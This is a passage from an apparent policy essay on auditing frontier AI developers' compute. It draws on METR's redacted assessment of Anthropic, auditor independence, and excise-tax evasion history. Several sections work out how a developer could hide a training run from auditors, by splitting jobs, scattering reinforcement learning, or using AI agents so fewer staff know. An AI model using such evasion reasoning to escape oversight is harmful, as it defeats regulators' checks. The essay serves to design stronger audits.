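The first large test was an assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would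 not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic could redact anything not already public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, METR freely shared its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for them. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

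These terms were still better than earlier ones. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions that time, but it had shown the reviewers only its internal risk report.

METR's access was useful even where the public could not see the evidence. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that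 the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", a mistake the company's own staff might have caught but had not.

The assessment did not settle how Anthropic divides its compute. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that it saw data on training compute in each area of work. But Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of the split between capabilities and safety partway through, before METR reached a conclusion. The 6% safety share that Anthropic reported for a week in July therefore did not get the outside check it needed. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop the check, such as lack of time, but a company should not be able to remove an item from its own audit.

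### Who appoints and pays

| | Who chooses the inspector | Who pays | Why the inspector gets access | Who can see the full findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excise officer in Britain | Excise commissioners | Government | Law | Excise office |
| Distillery auditor in the US | TTB | Government | Law | TTB |
| Illinois auditor from 2028 | Developer | Developer | Law | Auditor and developer, with no explicit right for the state |
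| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR, without payment from Anthropic | Anthropic's permission | METR and Anthropic |

An Illinois bill addresses the most obvious conflict of interest. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the auditor could have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and the fee could not depend on the result. But the developer may still decline to rehire an auditor who writes a harsh report.

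METR took no fee, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company. METR still needs Anthropic's permission to come back, and Bot Mutiny reports its own warning that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. He is right about the authority, and the comparison with bank supervisors fails because a bank cannot tell its supervisor to leave. But he goes too far in calling METR no meaningful check, since its reviewers publicly contradicted Anthropic on an important point.

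Good experimental evidence shows that how auditors are appointed matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and a second team re-measured some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

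Illinois could have developers pay into a fund, assign each developer an auditor from an approved list, change the assignment every few years, and have a second auditor repeat a sample of the work. The list might be very short at first because there are so few qualified auditors.

### Trade secrets

Anthropic said its redactions aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary. That is a fair reason to hide a training method from competitors, but a much weaker reason to hide it from a regulator whose staff are legally bound to keep it secret. American tax officials already see companies' private figures, and can go to prison for disclosing them. Mowshowitz similarly supports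 having Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

A compute total reveals less than a training method, but in October Anthropic also listed compute information as commercially sensitive. Seven weeks later, Kaplan published an upper limit on the compute used for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, so the sensitivity evidently depends on the level of detail. A law could name a few figures that companies may never redact from an audit, such as total chip-hours and the unexplained difference, and let them withhold the job-by-job log from everyone except the auditor and the regulator.

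An auditor with several developers' logs would be a target for thieves, because it would hold secrets that any of those developers would want. A gauger's notebook, by contrast, was worth little to a rival distiller. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models from it in March and probed its systems in May, when they tried and failed to reach internal data. It believes they got nothing sensitive. It would be safer for auditors to examine the logs on the developer's premises and take away only their results.

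### Staff and whistleblowers

METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic come to about 1,100 working hours, assuming a 40-hour week. Checking compute logs every two weeks at several companies would need a permanent staff, and most people who understand large training runs work for the companies or could. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Since working on the Carnegie report, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives companies' risk summaries, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

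An auditor who hopes to work for a developer next year has a reason to be lenient with it, even if nothing corrupt takes place. A regulator could require a waiting period before auditors join a company they have inspected, but it would have to pay them well enough to accept that condition. Paine made a similar argument for raising excise officers' salaries.

Auditors also need help from people inside the company, because a log may show that a job used 50,000 chip-hours but not that researchers described the job falsely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the state's new protections for these people. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report concerns, give monthly updates to the employee who reported, and send their officers and directors a summary every quarter. California's protections are weaker, and New York's law has none.

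An internal reporting channel works badly if the person who receives the reports is involved in the wrongdoing. An honest gauger in St. Louis who reported the fraud to his supervisor would have been reporting it to McDonald, who was part of it. Illinois also lets employees call a hotline run by the state's attorney general, and a compute law should let employees report directly to the auditor as well.

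## How much undeclared compute an accounting system can miss

Even honest, well-trained inspectors miss some of the tax. The tax gap is the difference between the tax legally due and the tax collected, and it includes losses from mistakes as well as fraud. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) puts the British gap for all excise duties at 5.5% in the 2024–25 tax year, down from 8.3% in 2005–06.

An excise office that collects 94.5% of the duty owed has done most of its job, but a regulator that could account for the same share of a large AI developer's chips might still miss an entire training run above the legal threshold.

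### What Britain fails to collect

HMRC estimates the excise gap mainly from the top down. It uses independent data on consumption to work out how much tax was due, then subtracts what it received.

Losses vary widely between products. The gap for tobacco duty is 13.8%, according to a Treasury minister's answer to a parliamentary question (Tomlinson, *Tobacco*, 2025). HMRC's *Outputs for April 2024 to March 2025* (2025) splits this into cigarettes and hand-rolling tobacco, and HMRC's *Tackling alcohol smuggling* has an older figure for alcohol. The evidence on fuel is weaker. *Up to £260 Million in Tax Owed to HMRC by Fuel Fraudsters*, an undated page by the fuel supplier Crown Oil, cites HMRC figures for the illicit share of the diesel market, which is not quite the same as a tax gap.

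| Product | Year | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-rolling tobacco | 2023–24 | 22.9% of duty |
| Cigarettes | 2023–24 | 10.5% of duty |
| Alcohol | 2020–21 | 9.9% of tax, or £1.2 billion |
| Diesel | Undated | Up to 2% of the market, about 6% in Northern Ireland |

All these figures are uncertain. HMRC first put the gap for all taxes in 2022–23 at 4.8%, then raised the estimate to 5.7% a year later and 6.6% the year after. The tobacco estimates also fluctuate. HMRC's *Outputs for April 2023 to March 2024* gives 6.9% for cigarettes and 33.3% for hand-rolling tobacco in 2022–23, so within a year the cigarette gap apparently rose by half while the hand-rolling gap fell by nearly a third. Smoking habits probably did not change that quickly. HMRC sensibly advises readers to look at the trend rather than the level.

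Tobacco companies think the official figure is far too low. Wholesale Manager's *JTI says estimate is ‘deeply flawed’ and calls for an overhaul* reports that the tobacco company JTI asked smokers to show their packs and estimated that 42% of cigarettes and 61% of hand-rolling tobacco had not paid British duty. Those shares can include tobacco bought legally abroad, and JTI would benefit from lower duties. But *Legal tobacco sales halve in four years as black market booms*, from the free-market think tank the Institute of Economic Affairs, reports that legal sales fell from the equivalent of 40.6 billion cigarettes in 2021 to 19.8 billion in 2025. Surveys show a much smaller fall in smoking. Some smokers may have cut down or partly switched to vaping, but it would not be surprising if HMRC had to revise its tobacco estimates upwards.

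A compute regulator would have nothing like a smoking survey. The nearest substitute is the number of chips sold, but that includes millions in transit or awaiting installation.

### Why the losses differ

One reason is that some goods carry much more tax for their size than others. Dividing the tax on HMRC's seizures by their quantity gives about £530 a kilo for hand-rolling tobacco, £13 a litre for spirits and 93p a litre for beer (the alcohol figures are from 2016–17). Someone who smuggles 20 kilos of tobacco in a suitcase therefore avoids more than £10,000 of tax, while someone who smuggles 20 litres of beer avoids less than £20.

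Price also matters to the customer. JTI's test buyers found illegal 50-gram pouches of tobacco for as little as £5, compared with a recommended price of £46.35 for a legal one.

Tax per kilo is only part of the explanation, since beer is bulky and gangs have still evaded a great deal of duty on it by the lorry-load. Diesel is also bulky, but inspectors can see the dye in it.

A developer can move a million chip-hours from one category to another by changing a database, so the difficulty of physically moving goods, which limits beer smuggling, would not limit false classification of compute.

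Landfill Tax, a British tax on dumping waste, is a useful comparison because much of the evasion happens at unauthorised sites. HMRC's *Tax gaps* (2026) estimates the Landfill Tax gap at 33.2% in 2024–25, up from 3.3% in 2005–06. The estimate rose partly because the law extended the tax to unauthorised sites in 2018 and HMRC began counting them. Better data on these sites later raised the estimates again. A compute regulator that measured errors only at registered data centres could similarly underestimate undeclared compute.

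### Whiskey at less than the tax

The clearest case of a tax that made evasion too profitable is the American Civil War tax on spirits. Congress raised it from 20 cents a gallon to 60 cents in March 1864, then to $1.50 in July and $2 from January 1865. Whiskey cost only a fraction of the tax to make.

David A. Wells, special commissioner of the revenue at the time, later wrote in *Practical Economics* (1885) that dealers openly sold whiskey for less than the tax on it. If a gallon cost 30 cents to make, an honest distiller had to charge at least $2.30 to cover that and the $2 tax, so anyone selling at $1.50 had almost certainly not paid the tax.

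In July 1868 Congress cut the tax to 50 cents. The table's totals come from the commissioner of internal revenue's annual reports and include licence fees and other charges on the trade. Fiscal years ended on 30 June.

| Fiscal year | Main tax per gallon | Receipts from spirits |
|---|---|---|
| 1864 | 20 cents, then 60 | $30.3 million |
| 1865 | $1.50, then $2 | $18.7 million |
| 1866 | $2 | $33.3 million |
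| 1867 | $2 | $33.5 million |
| 1868 | $2 | $18.7 million |
| 1869 | 50 cents | $45.1 million |
| 1870 | 50 cents | $55.6 million |

Receipts more than doubled in the first year after the rate was cut to a quarter of its previous level. The drop in 1865 was partly due to stockpiling rather than evasion, because distillers and speculators had rushed to pay the old rates before each increase and then sold from their stocks. Stockpiling does not explain the low receipts in 1868, three years after the last increase.

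Wells gave most of the credit to the lower rate, but the 1868 Act also introduced the controls described earlier and a separate charge of $4 a cask. Congress later raised the tax to 70 cents and, in 1875, to 90 cents, and receipts in fiscal 1876 were $56.4 million. So the government could collect a good deal more than 50 cents once it had better controls and had broken up the Whiskey Ring. As in Scotland after 1823, lower duty and tougher enforcement arrived together, so the revenue figures don't show how much each contributed. But the same controls would probably have worked less well at $2, when a distiller could afford a bribe four times as large.

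### When a false report pays

Economists usually write the choice as a simple condition, which Gary Becker set out in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Evasion pays when

G > p × F

where G is the gain, p the probability of detection and F the penalty. Suppose a distiller hid 1,000 gallons and would lose $5,000 if an officer caught him. At $2 a gallon he gained $2,000, so it was worth the risk unless he had at least a 40% chance of being caught. At 50 cents, a 10% chance was enough to deter him.

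The penalty for evasion includes everything the evader loses by being caught, not only the fine. In 2024–25, British officers seized tobacco worth about £703 million in tax, against an estimated £1.7 billion in tax lost on tobacco that got through. If all the seized tobacco was meant for British smokers, officers stopped a little under 30% of the illegal supply. Tax assessments and civil penalties came to only about £34 million. Smugglers therefore have more to fear from losing their stock, or going to prison, than from a fine.

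AI laws rely mostly on fines. The New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the penalty section of the RAISE Act, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Failing to publish or submit a required document is a violation, so a large developer that wrongly placed itself below 10^26 operations could face several violations at once, and three missing documents might cost it up to $7 million.

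A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed used in earlier examples, which would cost $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. The maximum first fine is 0.7% of that cost.

This comparison makes the fine look weaker than it is, because the developer pays for the chips whether or not it reports them. A false report saves it only the cost of the duties it avoids, which may be quite small under New York's present law. If those duties cost $2 million and the developer had an even chance of being caught and fined $7 million, it would do better to comply.

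Under a limit on training, the gain from cheating would be the value of the forbidden model. Suppose that was $500 million in extra profit. To deter the fraud, the penalty would have to exceed $1 billion if the chance of detection was 50%, and $5 billion if it was 10%. New York's fines would be too small to matter. The EU's would be more serious, since the AI Act allows the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $30 billion, the maximum fine would be $900 million, which would deter the fraud only if the chance of detection was above 56%.

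Reputation could matter more than any of these fines. If exposure cost a developer $2 billion through lost customers and a lower share price, a 10% chance of being caught would mean an expected loss of $200 million. That might be enough to keep a well-known company honest about a minor reporting duty, but it is less likely to be enough when the company thinks a hidden model could put it ahead of all its competitors. HMRC attributes 12% of Britain's total tax gap, about £7 billion, to large businesses, many of which also have reputations to protect, though that figure includes mistakes and disputes over what the law means.

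The risk of lawsuits also gives a company some reason to report its compute accurately. New York's Act doesn't let private citizens sue over violations, but a false compute figure could become evidence in a lawsuit about harm the model caused, and shareholders could sue if the company had repeated the figure in a financial filing.

A distiller can also lose his permit. None of the three states requires AI developers to hold a permit to train models. New York comes closest by barring large frontier developers from operating without a current disclosure statement, and losing access to New York would cost a developer far more than $3 million. But a company that has never admitted to crossing the threshold would not have filed a statement.

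### What a 6% error can hide

Now take a company with a million chips and an accounting system that could miss 6% of their use, the margin that Dean and Larsen hope better audits could achieve. That is equivalent to 60,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the time they need to reach the American threshold is

10^26 ÷ (60,000 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 4.2 million seconds

or about 48 days. They would reach the European threshold of 10^25 in under five.

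A million chips is a reasonable assumption, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI already had more computing power than a million H100s at the end of 2025. The next table shows how the result changes with the error.

| Share of use misreported | Equivalent number of chips | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8% (British tobacco duty gap) | 138,000 | 21 |
| 6% | 60,000 | 48 |
| 5.5% (British excise gap) | 55,000 | 53 |
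| 2% | 20,000 | 145 |
| 0.8% | 8,000 | 362 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,894 |

HMRC's revisions to the overall tax gap for 2022–23 add up to 1.8 percentage points. 1.8% of this company's chips would be 18,000, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in a little over five months. So a regulated run could be hidden within the uncertainty about the size of the gap alone.

A tax office that misses 6% of the duty loses 6% of the revenue. For a compute regulator, the harm from missing chip-hours depends on how they were used. They matter much more if they all went into one model, which the regulator then misses entirely, than if they come from thousands of small mistakes in unrelated projects.

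To rule out a hidden run of 10^26 operations over a year, the regulator would have to account for all but about 8,000 chips' worth of the year's use. That is 8% of a 100,000-chip fleet but only 0.8% of a million-chip one. A fixed percentage tolerance would therefore be lenient to the largest developers, which are most able to train dangerous models. It would be better to set the tolerance in chip-hours, about 69 million a year in this case, and reduce it as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold in a year, 60,000 chips could match the original run in eight days instead of 48.

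### Can the missing hours add up to a run?

The calculation assumes that a developer could use the missing 6% as a single block of chips. If the errors instead came to 86 minutes a day on every chip, the developer would have to stop and restart its whole fleet daily to use that time for training. Training one large model in the usual way requires the same tightly connected chips for weeks.

Reinforcement learning is easier to scatter because generating the samples can take most of the operations (77% in the earlier example), which ordinary inference clusters could do a little at a time. The remaining 23% would need about 13,800 connected chips for 48 days. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that New York's total includes reinforcement learning, so a developer could plausibly cross the threshold this way.

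A more general reply is that a big run needs people, data and continuous access to the chips, and all three leave evidence outside the compute ledger. This is a good reason not to treat the problem as pure arithmetic, but the three kinds of evidence are not equally strong.

**Data** is probably the weakest indicator of undeclared compute. The hypothetical run described earlier used 24 trillion tokens, which would take up 96 terabytes at four bytes each. A large developer would already have most of that data for its declared models, and a copy would hardly stand out among everything else it stores.

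Continuous access provides better evidence. Data from the job scheduler and network would show thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks, which is unusual for customer service. Electricity data would not help much, because the company would have attributed the power to other declared work. A sample of 30 projects like Dean and Larsen's, but drawn from all the company's compute, would have an 84% chance of including part of a hidden run that used 6% of the total. Over three fortnightly reports, the chance would be more than 99%. The auditor would still have to recognise the run, which would be difficult if the company had split it into hundreds of harmless-looking jobs and removed the links between them.

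Staff testimony could be the strongest evidence of undeclared compute, because engineers have to plan a large run, fix it when it breaks and test the result, and any of them could talk. But the Whiskey Ring operated for years with more than a hundred people in it, so involving many people does not guarantee an early leak when they share the profits. AI agents, which already lead some of Anthropic's research, may also reduce the number of people who need to know. Staff who sincerely believe that their project is safety research will also see nothing to report.

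The finished model is harder to explain away. If the company sells it, outsiders can test it and ask which declared run produced it. They can't do this with a model used only internally, so an auditor should be able to demand a list of every model the staff and their agents use, then check that each one has a record of enough training compute to account for what it can do.
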